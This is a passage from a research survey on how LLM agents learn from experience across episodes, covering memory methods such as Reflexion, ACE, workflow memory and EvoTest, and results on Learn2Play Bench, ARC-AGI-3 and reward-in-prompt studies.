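Retrieval by similarity works only if similar requests need similar lessons. Chen and colleagues describe two groups of requests that used the same software tools but needed opposite lessons. In one group, the agent had to ask the user for missing details, while in the other it had all the details and lost points for asking. The requests looked so alike that the harness could easily retrieve the wrong lesson. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept their method simple by only adding lessons, so if the judge mistakes a failure for a success,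 the resulting bad advice stays in the store.

### Workflows taken from successes

Some experience is more useful as a procedure than as advice. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a model searches successful trajectories for routines that are likely to recur. Each routine becomes a workflow, with a description of its purpose and a series of steps that each give the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The model replaces details with placeholders, so a search for dry cat food becomes a search for "{product-name}".

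In the version that learns during use, a language model judges each attempt, and the harness adds workflows only from those judged successful. These workflows are then included in the agent's prompt for later tasks on the same website. Workflows can build on each other. For example, after learning to find a place by name on a map site, the agent began a longer routine for finding its postal code with those steps. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) notes that a store of workflows stays compact because it grows with the variety of routines, not the number of attempts.

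The method ignores failures, and Ouyang and colleagues consider this a waste of useful evidence. An agent that hasn't yet succeeded at anything has no workflows, so the method helps least in the unfamiliar environments where the agent needs it most. A workflow can also include unnecessary steps from a successful attempt, and it may stop working if the website changes.

### Maintained playbooks

A memory that a model rewrites in full can fail abruptly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in an agent that used an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet. After 60 updates, the agent's memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved without a memory.

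ACE stores memory as a playbook of separate entries, each containing one strategy, fact or common mistake. Each entry also has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the agent found it helpful and how often harmful. A generator attempts the task and marks the entries that helped or misled it. A reflector then draws lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns them into a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook, so a language model never rewrites the whole text and an update can't accidentally erase the rest. From time to time, the harness compares embeddings to find and remove duplicates.

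Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed instructions than with short, general ones. ACE relies on this, but its playbook brings back some of the drawbacks of a long context. The counters are also only as reliable as the generator's assessment of what helped.

### Files the agent edits itself

In the methods so far, the harness controls when the memory is updated, but the agent can also decide this itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a folder in which it can view, create, edit, rename and delete files. The files stay on the developer's own system between sessions. Built-in instructions tell the model to look through the folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context window "might be reset at any moment".

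For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session starts by reading both and ends by updating the log. The agent should tick off a feature only after testing it end to end, because the next session will have no other way to verify the log.

This arrangement is flexible, but it fails if the agent doesn't write anything down. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions about whole books through a small context window, with a tool for taking notes. GPT-5.5 wrote no notes across 337 test questions, although its instructions described the tool. It answered 13.1% correctly, compared with 56.7% when it had the full book in its window. The missing notes may not explain the whole difference, and a harness that required notes more strictly might get the model to write them. Still,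 the result shows that a capable model may not take notes even when it can. Agents can also write too much. Anthropic suggests an extra instruction for cases where Claude fills the folder with clutter, and advises developers to delete files that haven't been used for a long time.

### Rewriting the prompt or the harness

Other methods use experience to change how the agent works. *GEPA* (2025) starts with a prompt, runs the agent on a sample of tasks, and has a model read the trajectories, diagnose the problems and propose a better prompt. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts and can combine the strengths of several. A prompt can stay in the pool if it is the best at some tasks, even if its average score is lower. The final prompt contains the lessons, so the agent no longer needs the trajectories. According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues, the method favours short prompts, which can leave out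 details that matter in a specialised field.

EvoTest changes more than the prompt. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, designed it for repeated attempts at the same text adventure. One agent plays an episode, and a second reads the transcript and proposes new configurations. A configuration includes the prompt, a memory of successful and failed actions, settings such as the randomness of the model's output, and code that reduces the game's long history to milestones. To choose a configuration for the next episode, the harness calculates

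score = μ + β√(log N / (1 + n))

where μ is the configuration's average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has used it, N is the total number of trials, and β sets how strongly the rule favours configurations with few trials. Suppose that β is 10 and there have been four trials. The old configuration averaged 30 points over three of them, and a new one earned 20 in the fourth. The old one scores 30 + 5.9 = 35.9 and the new one 20 + 8.3 = 28.3, so the agent goes back to the old one. This protects it from a bad rewrite, although averages over so few episodes are mostly noise.

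EvoTest's success memory records only the action immediately before each rise in the score, and suggests that action again if the same situation recurs. This is a weakness because an earlier action that made the rise possible, such as picking up a key 20 moves before, gets no credit. The agent has to learn about such actions through the prompt.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest by letting a coding agent rewrite the harness program itself, including how the harness builds prompts and what it stores. The agent has a folder with the code, scores and full logs of every earlier version. One evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of logs. The folder is typically far larger than the agent's context window, so the agent searches it and opens only what it needs. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. A typical run tested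 about 60 harnesses.

Lee and colleagues also tested the value of full logs on a text classification task. When the coding agent saw only code and scores, its harnesses had a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding model-written summaries raised this to 34.9%, while access to the full logs raised it to 50.0%. The summaries evidently left out information the agent needed to diagnose failures. This way of learning takes a lot of computation because every proposal needs a new round of scored tasks.

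A change to a shared prompt or program also affects every later task, including tasks it is wrong for. Chen and colleagues point out that a rule suited to the current tasks can interfere with tasks the agent has not yet seen, and that a later rewrite can erase the rule.

### A false rule on the lever machine

A note can do lasting damage, as the lever machine from the first section shows. In the first episode, the agent won one coin each from levers 3, 4, 1 and 2, in that order, and won the fourth coin on its tenth and last pull. The true rule is that the paying lever moves one place to the right after each win and returns to lever 1 after lever 4.

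Suppose that the agent uses Reflexion, and its note after this episode reads: "Each lever pays once per episode. After it has paid, leave it alone." This fits all four coins, and also the two failed pulls on lever 3 after it had paid. In the second episode, the paying lever starts at 2:

| Pull | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
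| Coins | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After five pulls, every lever has paid. The agent concludes there is nothing left to win and stays on lever 1 for the rest of the episode. It earns four coins again, and will probably write in its next note that the rule is confirmed. An agent that knew the true rule would have moved to lever 2 and finished with nine coins.

The first episode ended before the agent could find out whether a lever could win twice. The transcript left that question open and preserved the order of the wins, but the note omitted the order and stated a guess as a rule. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a similar problem with compaction: once the history is gone, an agent can't tell a plan it wrote itself from a fact it established. The agent at the levers has no transcript to check its note against, and as long as it follows the note, it won't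 make the pull that would prove the note wrong.

With ACE, the same mistake might be one entry among several. Suppose that the reflector draws two lessons from the first episode:

- Entry A: after a coin, the next coin comes from the next lever to the right.
- Entry B: each lever pays only once per episode.

Both entries fit the four coins of the second episode, so the generator may well mark both as helpful. The counters therefore don't show which entry is false. But entry A is still in the playbook, and after the fourth coin it predicts a coin from lever 2, while B predicts none from any lever. A single pull on lever 2 would show which entry is right, and the curator could then correct B without changing A. Nothing in ACE makes the agent try this, although it would lose nothing by doing so, because if B were true the remaining pulls would be worthless anyway.

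## Do current models improve over repeated attempts in unfamiliar environments?

Experiments in 2025 gave little reason to think that language models learn much from repeated attempts. The best models of late 2026 improve substantially over five or ten attempts at games with unfamiliar rules, but they still fall well short of perfect play, and their results depend heavily on the harness.

### Mixed results in 2025

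*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on four small games. The games were a choice between two slot machines, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, the Tower of Hanoi, and a game of delivering a message while avoiding an enemy. The paper compared a plain agent with agents that also wrote reflections, planned up to three moves ahead, or revised a list of rules of thumb after each episode.

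The results varied widely. In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 3 8B with reflections and revised rules of thumb had a median score of 26, compared with 17 for the plain agent, but its three runs ranged from 12 to 36. On the slot machines, where an agent only has to count past wins, planning and reflection lowered the same model's score from 40 to 34. Wong and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of self-learning, but their study was not a strong test of it. The prompt included each game's manual, so the agents did not have to discover the rules. Only the rules of thumb carried over from one episode to the next. The published scores are also averages over all episodes, so they cannot show whether later episodes went better than earlier ones.

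He et al. tested repeated attempts more directly. Their benchmark, J-TTL, uses six published text adventures, including *Zork I*. The agent plays the same game several times from the same starting point, with at most 110 moves per episode. Its result is the total score over all episodes divided by the highest possible total. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent that kept nothing between episodes averaged 0.11. Showing it the full transcripts of earlier episodes raised this only to 0.13. Reflexion, in which the agent writes notes on its failures, reached 0.32. Their own method, EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's prompt and settings between episodes, reached 0.47. Results with Claude Sonnet 4 were similar.

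EvoTest's scores varied widely between games, from 0.94 in *Detective* to 0.14 in *Zork I*. The method also relied on another model, OpenAI's o3, to read the transcripts and write the changes. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B did this instead, EvoTest scored lower than Reflexion in two of the three games tested. All six games are old and public, so o3 may have recognised some of them, in which case part of the improvement came from recall.

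Yang, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations*, largely avoided that problem by inventing customers. In their benchmark, BELA, an agent acting as a shop assistant questions a customer and then recommends one product from a category such as hair gel or packaged rice. GPT-4o plays the customer, following a written description of a personality. Every product has a score for how much this customer would like it, and the agent's regret is the difference between the best available score and the score of the product it recommended. The customer comments on the recommendation and then returns to shop in a different category, so anything the agent has learned about the customer's tastes should help.

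In the current version of the study, none of the three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, lowered its regret over ten episodes. Within a single conversation, however, GPT-5.4's recommendations improved as it asked more questions.

One possible explanation is that a customer's taste in one product, such as hair gel, reveals nothing about their taste in another, such as rice. To check this, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five times on each episode, kept one run with good questions about the customer, and used it as the history for the next episode. With these histories, regret fell from episode to episode and the agent needed fewer questions. In one example, it began by asking whether the customer wanted a solar-powered or a low-voltage product, and by the tenth episode it was confirming a preference for natural and sustainable materials. Selecting good runs should lower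 regret in every episode, including the first, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

The useful information was therefore available, and GPT-5.4 could use it once it was in the context window, but the model didn't ask for it on its own. This may be partly because agents were instructed to ask as few questions as they thought necessary, which discourages questions that only help with a later purchase.

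### Twenty new games

Results are more encouraging on Learn2Play Bench, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026. In each of its 20 text games, the agent receives a goal and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the hidden rules from the game's replies. In one game it assigns rooms to the guests of a haunted inn, in another it combines ingredients to make gems, and in a third it tests a machine and then predicts its outputs. The same actions always produce the same result.

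Ten of the games are identical in every episode, and the other ten keep the same rules but change details such as the guests or the menu. Agents play ten episodes of each of the five hardest games and five episodes of each of the others, and the hardest games count three times as much in the averages. Each agent plays every game in three trials and starts each trial with no experience. A score of 100 matches a reference score, which is the proven maximum for most games.

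Li and colleagues tested eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. The table shows nine of them. The best score is the highest score in a trial, averaged over trials and games. Learning gain compares the last few episodes with the first few.

| Model in OpenCode | Average score | Best score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 80.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | 76.2 | 23.8 |
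| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 74.5 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | 72.5 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.2 | 68.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.1 | 57.0 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39.9 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | 34.0 | 9.2 |

Every model improved, and the improvements are too large to be due to chance. Learning gain varied between trials with a standard deviation of 3 to 6 points, so an average of three trials has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points. The order of the leading models is much less certain, since Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, improved by only 2.2 points more than Opus 5.5. In a game about discovering chemical reactions, GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score in all three trials, taking three episodes on average.

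The stateless controls show how much the agents owed to memory. Li and colleagues ran them on three models in a simpler harness, which queries the model separately for every action. In the same harness, they also ran agents that saw the complete record of earlier episodes:

| Model | Average, no memory | Average, complete record | Gain | Best score, no memory | Best score, complete record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
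| Kimi K3 | 31.9 | 48.0 | 16.1 | 54.7 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6 | 48.2 | 11.6 | 53.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 30.5 | 37.3 | 6.8 | 48.7 | 48.7 |

All three models benefited from the record, whereas without it none improved noticeably between the early and late episodes.

The last two columns are a harder test, because an agent with no memory also gets five or ten chances to be lucky. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 reached higher best scores with the record than without it, so memory helped them beyond what extra tries alone would. GPT-5 Mini's average rose with the record but its best score stayed the same, possibly because the record helped it repeat its better attempts but not find anything better.

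### The effect of the harness

The same model can learn much more in one harness than in another. Opus 5 averaged 48.2 in the simple harness with the complete record, 53.8 in OpenCode, and 62.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 41.1 in OpenCode and 54.8 in OpenAI's Codex, and its learning gain rose from 14.5 to 22.2 points. Switching from OpenCode to Codex helped GPT-5.6 Sol nearly as much as staying in OpenCode and replacing the model with GPT-6 Astra would have.

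Li and colleagues think this is because developers train models in their own harnesses and adapt the harnesses to the models, but did not test this explanation. The simple harness is also more restrictive because it asks for one action at a time, whereas OpenCode lets the model carry out several actions at once, reread earlier feedback or write a program. In one trial of the machine game, Opus 5 wrote code in the fourth episode to find a formula that fitted its observations. In the fifth, it also checked whether any other formula would fit. It scored 100 in both episodes.

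A better harness can also be cheaper. An episode with Opus 5 cost about $2.57 in OpenCode and $0.65 in Claude Code.

Weaker models may not benefit from this freedom. GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3 in OpenCode, below the 30.5 it averaged in the simple harness with no memory. It also used fewer tokens per episode in OpenCode, so it may have done less work when it could choose how much to do. Its learning gain of 9.2 points came from a very low start, and its best scores in OpenCode averaged only 34.0.

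### Applying a rule to a new case

To test how far agents had learned rules and not just sequences of moves, Li and colleagues made a second version of each of the ten games with changing details. In the second version, the first instance repeated for ten episodes.

Most models learned more slowly when the instance changed than when it repeated. In OpenCode, Gemini 3.7 Flash improved by 4.49 points per episode with repeated instances and by 2.34 with changing ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.72 and 1.78. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 slowed by less than one point per episode, which could easily be noise, and Qwen 3.8 Max did not slow. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol learned about as fast with changing instances (2.71) as with repeated ones (2.51), so the model alone does not explain its slower learning with changing instances in OpenCode.

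The transcripts show that the better learners needed fewer actions to work out what to do in each new situation. In an office game, the agent has to win over a series of bosses, and the items on each boss's desk hint at which actions that boss prefers. By the tenth episode of one trial, Opus 5 had learned this connection. It often chose an effective action immediately and scored 137 points, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash spent one action testing each new boss and scored 84. Claude Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67. All three had 30 actions.

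GPT-5 Mini failed in a simpler way in the game about choosing dishes for a king. In three of the five episodes of one trial, it served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and found that sourness made no difference. It later ruled out temperature and then tested saltiness.

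### Knowing a rule but playing badly

An agent may also discover a rule and still not play well. In the haunted inn, Opus 5 worked out that actors and scholars can't have adjacent rooms, and that guests with lanterns can't have the room with a mirror. It then gave each guest the first room that seemed safe, until no safe room remained for the last actor. In the next episode, it kept some rooms free for guests with fewer options. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests had also changed, so the better plan may not explain the increase.

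Agents also stopped looking for improvements too early. In the gem game, after one failed attempt to combine valuable gems, Opus 5 wrote that it should "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and repeated a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791. These examples come from individual transcripts, some from episodes after the scored ones, so they don't show how common such failures are.

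### Raw history against processed memory

Li and colleagues argue that complete records can support better learning than summaries, rules or workflows, because the agent can return to the original evidence when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. They compared several memory methods in the simple harness:

| Method | Kimi K3 average | Kimi K3 learning gain | Opus 5 average | Opus 5 learning gain |
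|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31.9 | 0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete record | 48.0 | 16.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 |
| Reflexion | 40.4 | 14.8 | 48.8 | 11.6 |
| EvoTest | 48.0 | 1.8 | 51.3 | 9.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 | 8.3 | 45.3 | 12.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.0 | 4.8 | 37.8 | 0.7 |

The results for Kimi K3 partly support the claim. The complete record's average score was 7.6 points higher than Reflexion's, with a standard error of about 2.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But its learning gain was only 2.1 points higher, with a standard error of about 3.6, and EvoTest had the same average score as the complete record.

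The claim does not hold for Opus 5. EvoTest had the highest average and ReasoningBank the highest learning gain, though the complete record's differences from both are small enough to be noise. With GPT-5 Mini, the complete record had the highest average (37.3), but Reflexion had higher best scores (53.5, compared with 48.7 for the complete record). The results suggest that a complicated memory system is often no better than keeping everything, but they don't show that processing experience generally makes learning worse.

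Kimi K3 averaged 16 points higher with EvoTest than with no memory, yet its score hardly improved between the early and late episodes. A quick improvement after the first episode explains only part of this, because a score that jumped from 32 to 52 and stayed there would still have shown a learning gain of 10 points in a five-episode game. Either the agent did better from the first episode, before it had learned anything, or it later lost some of its gains.

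Li and colleagues support their explanation with the example of an EvoTest agent in the gem game. The agent had tried only one combination of more valuable gems, jade with opal, and got slag. Its prompt for a later episode prohibited a whole range of combinations it had never tried. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this case does not prove that such mistakes caused the difference in the averages. Opus 5 made almost the same mistake in OpenCode, where its earlier attempts were still available in the session. An agent that keeps the evidence can correct a false rule, but it still has to doubt the rule and check.

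Using complete records also costs more than Reflexion. With Kimi K3, the agent using them read 1.26 million tokens per episode, compared with 0.38 million for Reflexion, and cost almost twice as much. With Opus 5, it cost nearly four times as much.

Complete records worked well with the newer models, but in He and colleagues' text adventures, full transcripts added almost nothing, while Reflexion nearly tripled the score. The newer models are probably better at using a long history, but the games also differ, and neither study separates the effect of the models from that of the games.

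### The best players and the average player

According to Li and colleagues, top human players still score higher than any agent. The best human result, measured by each player's highest score, was 84.3. Opus 5 in Claude Code reached 81.8, and Opus 5.5 in OpenCode reached 80.1.

The human figure comes from a different player in each game. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game without AI tools or code, and Li and colleagues selected the one with the highest score. In the game about chemical reactions, the selected player had a perfect score from the first episode, so that score could not improve. The agents' result is the average of only three trials per game.

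The average over all the students is much lower:

| Player | Average score | Best score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 53.5 | 84.3 | 21.6 |
| Average student | 31.2 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 62.3 | 81.8 | 27.1 |
| Kimi K3 with no memory | 31.9 | 54.7 | 0.3 |

The average student improved about as much as Gemini 3.7 Flash and less than half as much as the strongest agents. The students' average score was close to that of Kimi K3 with no memory. Their best scores were lower than those of every agent Li and colleagues tested except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. Even the best students scored lower on average than Opus 5 in Claude Code, although their learning slope was slightly steeper (7.33 points per episode, compared with 6.59).

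The comparison is not entirely fair to the students. They received a bonus only for the highest scores, and some may not have tried very hard. The agents in OpenCode and Claude Code could also write programs, which is a large advantage in a game like the one with the machine. In that game, the two best students tested the machine at least 57 times over the first three episodes and at most once in the last two.

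Li and colleagues also compared the three best students in each game with Opus 5 under the six memory conditions. On games that repeat exactly, the students varied their actions more than Opus 5 did. After a drop in score, the students' next episode was their best so far in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for Opus 5. This may reflect a real difference in how people explore, but 39 cases are few, and selecting players for their highest scores favours people who reached new personal bests.

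### ARC-AGI-3

The largest change in 2026 came on *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of 135 visual games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player receives no instructions or goal. It has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use this over a series of levels that combine earlier ideas in harder ways. Twenty-five of the games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and use mostly different mechanics.

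This differs from Learn2Play Bench in an important way. An agent does not replay a whole game to improve on its previous result. The score covers its first encounter with the game, so learning has to happen within and between levels. If a human baseline player needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the level score is

S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline player gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15.

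The squared ratio penalises trial and error, which takes far more moves than learning a game's rule and then acting on it. A small neural network won a 2025 competition on an early version of the benchmark, scoring 12.58% on the hidden games. It learned which actions would change the picture and searched through as many possibilities as it could.

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games, 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. An agent that completed only the easy first level of every five-level game, as fast as the baseline player, would have scored 1/15, or 6.7%. The models tested at launch therefore rarely completed even that level efficiently.

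The ARC Prize Foundation contrasts these scores with the performance of humans, who "can solve 100% of the environments". At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, which doesn't mean that a typical person can complete them all. The baseline for a level is the performance of the middle player among those who finished it, or of the less efficient of the middle two if their number is even. Because it excludes everyone who gave up, this baseline is a higher standard than the average person's performance, as is the one set by the selected students in Learn2Play Bench.

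Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize released both figures on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

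### Learning, training or harness?

The harness accounts for a large part of these results. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher in the adapted harness than in the standard one. Both harnesses allow some memory during a game. According to ARC Prize, the standard one carries forward notes the model saves, while the adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

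An agent without that reasoning may still see that it pressed a key and that a block moved, but not what it was testing or which explanations it had already rejected. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty in learning over time to lost reasoning and the removal of old text. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every model to keep comparisons fair. Willison notes that the GPT-6 Astra run with the adapted harness cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run, so the better score did not come from buying more computation.

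This harness effect is evidence of learning during play, because the weights were the same in both conditions and the main difference was how much the model kept of what it had worked out. The effect is an imperfect measure of that learning, since the agent may also have lost plans, which are useful but are not knowledge about the game. A direct test would start each level by erasing everything the agent had learned, then measure how much its score fell.

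A harness can also contain knowledge supplied by its builders. Before the launch, researchers designed one around three public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different game. The Foundation concludes that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. Its own example is less clear, since the researchers did not have the game on which the score rose when they built the harness. The adapted harness for GPT-6 Astra seems less open to this objection, because ARC Prize says it manages context and does not give advice on how to play.

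Most of the remaining rise must come from training. GPT-6 Astra scored about 62 points more than Opus 4.6 scored at launch without any special harness. Training may have made newer models better in general at exploring, forming hypotheses and testing them. Or developers may have trained them on many similar games, so that a new one contains fewer surprises. The Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, and warns that models could also train on generated imitations of ARC-AGI-3. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

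Even so, prior training probably did not replace learning during play. The private games come without instructions, and the Foundation designed them to differ from the public ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model completed levels in fewer actions than the human baseline. However much it had practiced similar games, it had to work out each game's rules from its own observations.

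GPT-6 Astra also improved on Learn2Play Bench, a set of text games by a different group of designers, gaining 23.8 points. Practice on coloured grids like those in ARC-AGI-3 would not have taught it facts specific to these games, such as what a fictional king likes to eat. But its average score was 56.1 and its best scores averaged 76.2, so its near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that it can quickly master any unfamiliar environment.

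## Do models learn from rewards in the prompt or imitate their own earlier attempts?

An agent's record of earlier episodes contains both its attempts and the rewards they earned. On Learn2Play Bench, agents with the complete record did better than agents without it, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the rewards from that of the attempts. The agent may use the rewards to decide which actions to repeat and which to avoid, as in reinforcement learning. Or the attempts alone may help, because the agent imitates them as examples of plausible answers. An agent that only imitates would do badly on any task where its usual answers are wrong.

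Researchers can test this by changing the rewards and keeping the attempts the same. Their results conflict, partly because they define rewards differently.

### Evidence that rewards matter

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) reported an early positive result. In one of its tests, Banking77, a model reads a bank customer's message and has to name which of 77 categories it belongs to, without ever seeing a list of them. After each guess, the test harness adds the message, the guess and a verdict in words ("right" or "wrong") to a record of past attempts. Over 10,000 messages, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. With a context window full of correct demonstrations, it reached 86.2%.

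The harness behind this result kept only the correct guesses, and showed the model a random tenth of them each time. Monea and colleagues also tried other rules for what to keep. The table gives the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on Banking77 and on a similar test with 150 categories:

| What the record contains | 77 categories | 150 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting accuracy) | 17.2% | 24.6% |
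| Correct guesses only | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| All guesses, true verdicts | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All guesses, no verdicts | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All guesses, inverted verdicts | 28.2% | 44.8% |

Guesses without verdicts helped, probably because they showed the model what the category names look like. True verdicts added about 15 to 20 points more, so the model made some use of them. But the largest gains came when the harness removed the wrong guesses. The model then doesn't need to interpret rewards, because the harness has already used them to select correct demonstrations from the model's own guesses.

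Monea and colleagues also replaced the category names with meaningless ones such as "label_1043", so that the model could not guess a category from its name. Llama's accuracy on the 77 categories still rose from 2.0% to 45.4% when the harness kept only correct guesses. Accuracy did not improve without rewards, so the reward was clearly necessary here, although the harness again did the filtering.

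In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) removed the filter and put every earlier attempt in the prompt, good or bad, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number. The prompt also includes an instruction that alternates between trying something completely different and trying to beat the best attempt so far. In a second version, the model chooses between the two.

One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 scored every step from 0 to 3 according to whether 24 still seemed reachable. The agent solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% for sampling without a record and 44% for Reflexion.

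In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best score per task averaged 88 out of 100 with this method and 75 when it simply tried again. Results were less consistent in competition mathematics. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of one set of problems with the method and 23% with Reflexion. On another set, in its reasoning mode, it scored 80% with the method and 83% with one based on written self-criticism.

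Song and colleagues then set all the rewards to zero, and performance fell. It also fell when they kept only the last three attempts, and when they asked for different attempts each time without showing any rewards. So the improvement did not come only from trying many different answers.

Song and colleagues' most direct test used 30 scientific papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model saw only a paper's title and had to write its abstract. The reward was, roughly, the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the draft. After 200 attempts with rewards, the score reached 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent drafts and 0.46 for Reflexion. The model could not have remembered these abstracts, so apart from the title, the score was its only source of information about them. But a longer draft contains more of the right words by chance,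 so the model may have learned little more than to write at length. Song and colleagues did not run the same procedure with false scores, which would have shown how much of the rise depended on the rewards.

They also examined Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the prompt influence each new token. They randomly assigned each attempt a reward of 1 or 10 and measured how much attention it received. In 597 of 2,048 heads (29%), attention depended significantly on the reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some of these heads gave more attention to attempts with high rewards, and others to attempts with low ones. The reward therefore affects the model's internal processing, but this result doesn't show how much it changes what the model writes.

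### What happens when the rewards are false

Kwon and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour directly. They had Qwen-3.5-9B repeat 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks: ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The record contained the raw attempts, as in Song and colleagues' method. The rewards were true in one condition and random, missing, or flipped in the others. Flipping gave the best attempt the lowest reward and the worst attempt the highest.

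In every condition, the agent did better than one without a record, and by similar amounts. Flipped rewards lowered performance slightly on the programming tasks. The differences between true, random and missing rewards were not statistically significant, but they may have been large enough to matter. On HumanEval+, where scores run from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.037 higher with true rewards than with missing ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.056 to 0.130, so the data are consistent with a benefit as large as 0.13.

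In this first experiment, the agents in different conditions also accumulated different attempts. Kwon and colleagues then gave every condition the same five attempts and changed only the rewards. They tested six models on 30 tasks from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 pairs of task and model. They called a pair reward-sensitive if the model did better with true rewards than it did with random rewards, with flipped rewards and with no record. Only 14 pairs were reward-sensitive. In another 133, the record helped, but true rewards did not beat both random and flipped rewards. In the remaining 213, the record did not help.

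The figure of 14 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tie counts as insensitive to rewards even when the task was too easy for rewards to make a difference. The record helped in 147 pairs. If rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards would come first among the three conditions by luck in at least a third of these pairs, or about 49. They came first in only 14, so ties were probably common. This would happen if the models often solved a short exercise equally well in all three conditions. The reward-sensitive share was higher when attempts accumulated, and on MBPP+ half of the tasks that improved were reward-sensitive.

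### The pull of earlier attempts

Kwon and colleagues also measured how strongly a model tends to repeat an attempt it has been shown. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B a record M of ten attempts and calculated

ΔLOO(τ) = log π(τ | M) − log π(τ | M without τ)

Here π(τ | M) is the probability that the model writes attempt τ after reading the record, and the logarithms are averages per token. A positive value means that the model is more likely to write the attempt if it has just seen it. They also had the model write 500 programs in each condition and counted how many had the same structure as the attempt in question. For the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring attempts in the record, the results were:

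| Condition | Worst attempt, ΔLOO | Worst attempt, repeated | Best attempt, ΔLOO | Best attempt, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | – | 0.7% | – | 1.1% |
| Record without rewards | 0.416 | 3.1% | 0.162 | 1.8% |
| True rewards | 0.360 | 2.5% | 0.173 | 3.0% |
| This attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 3.0% | 0.145 | 1.6% |

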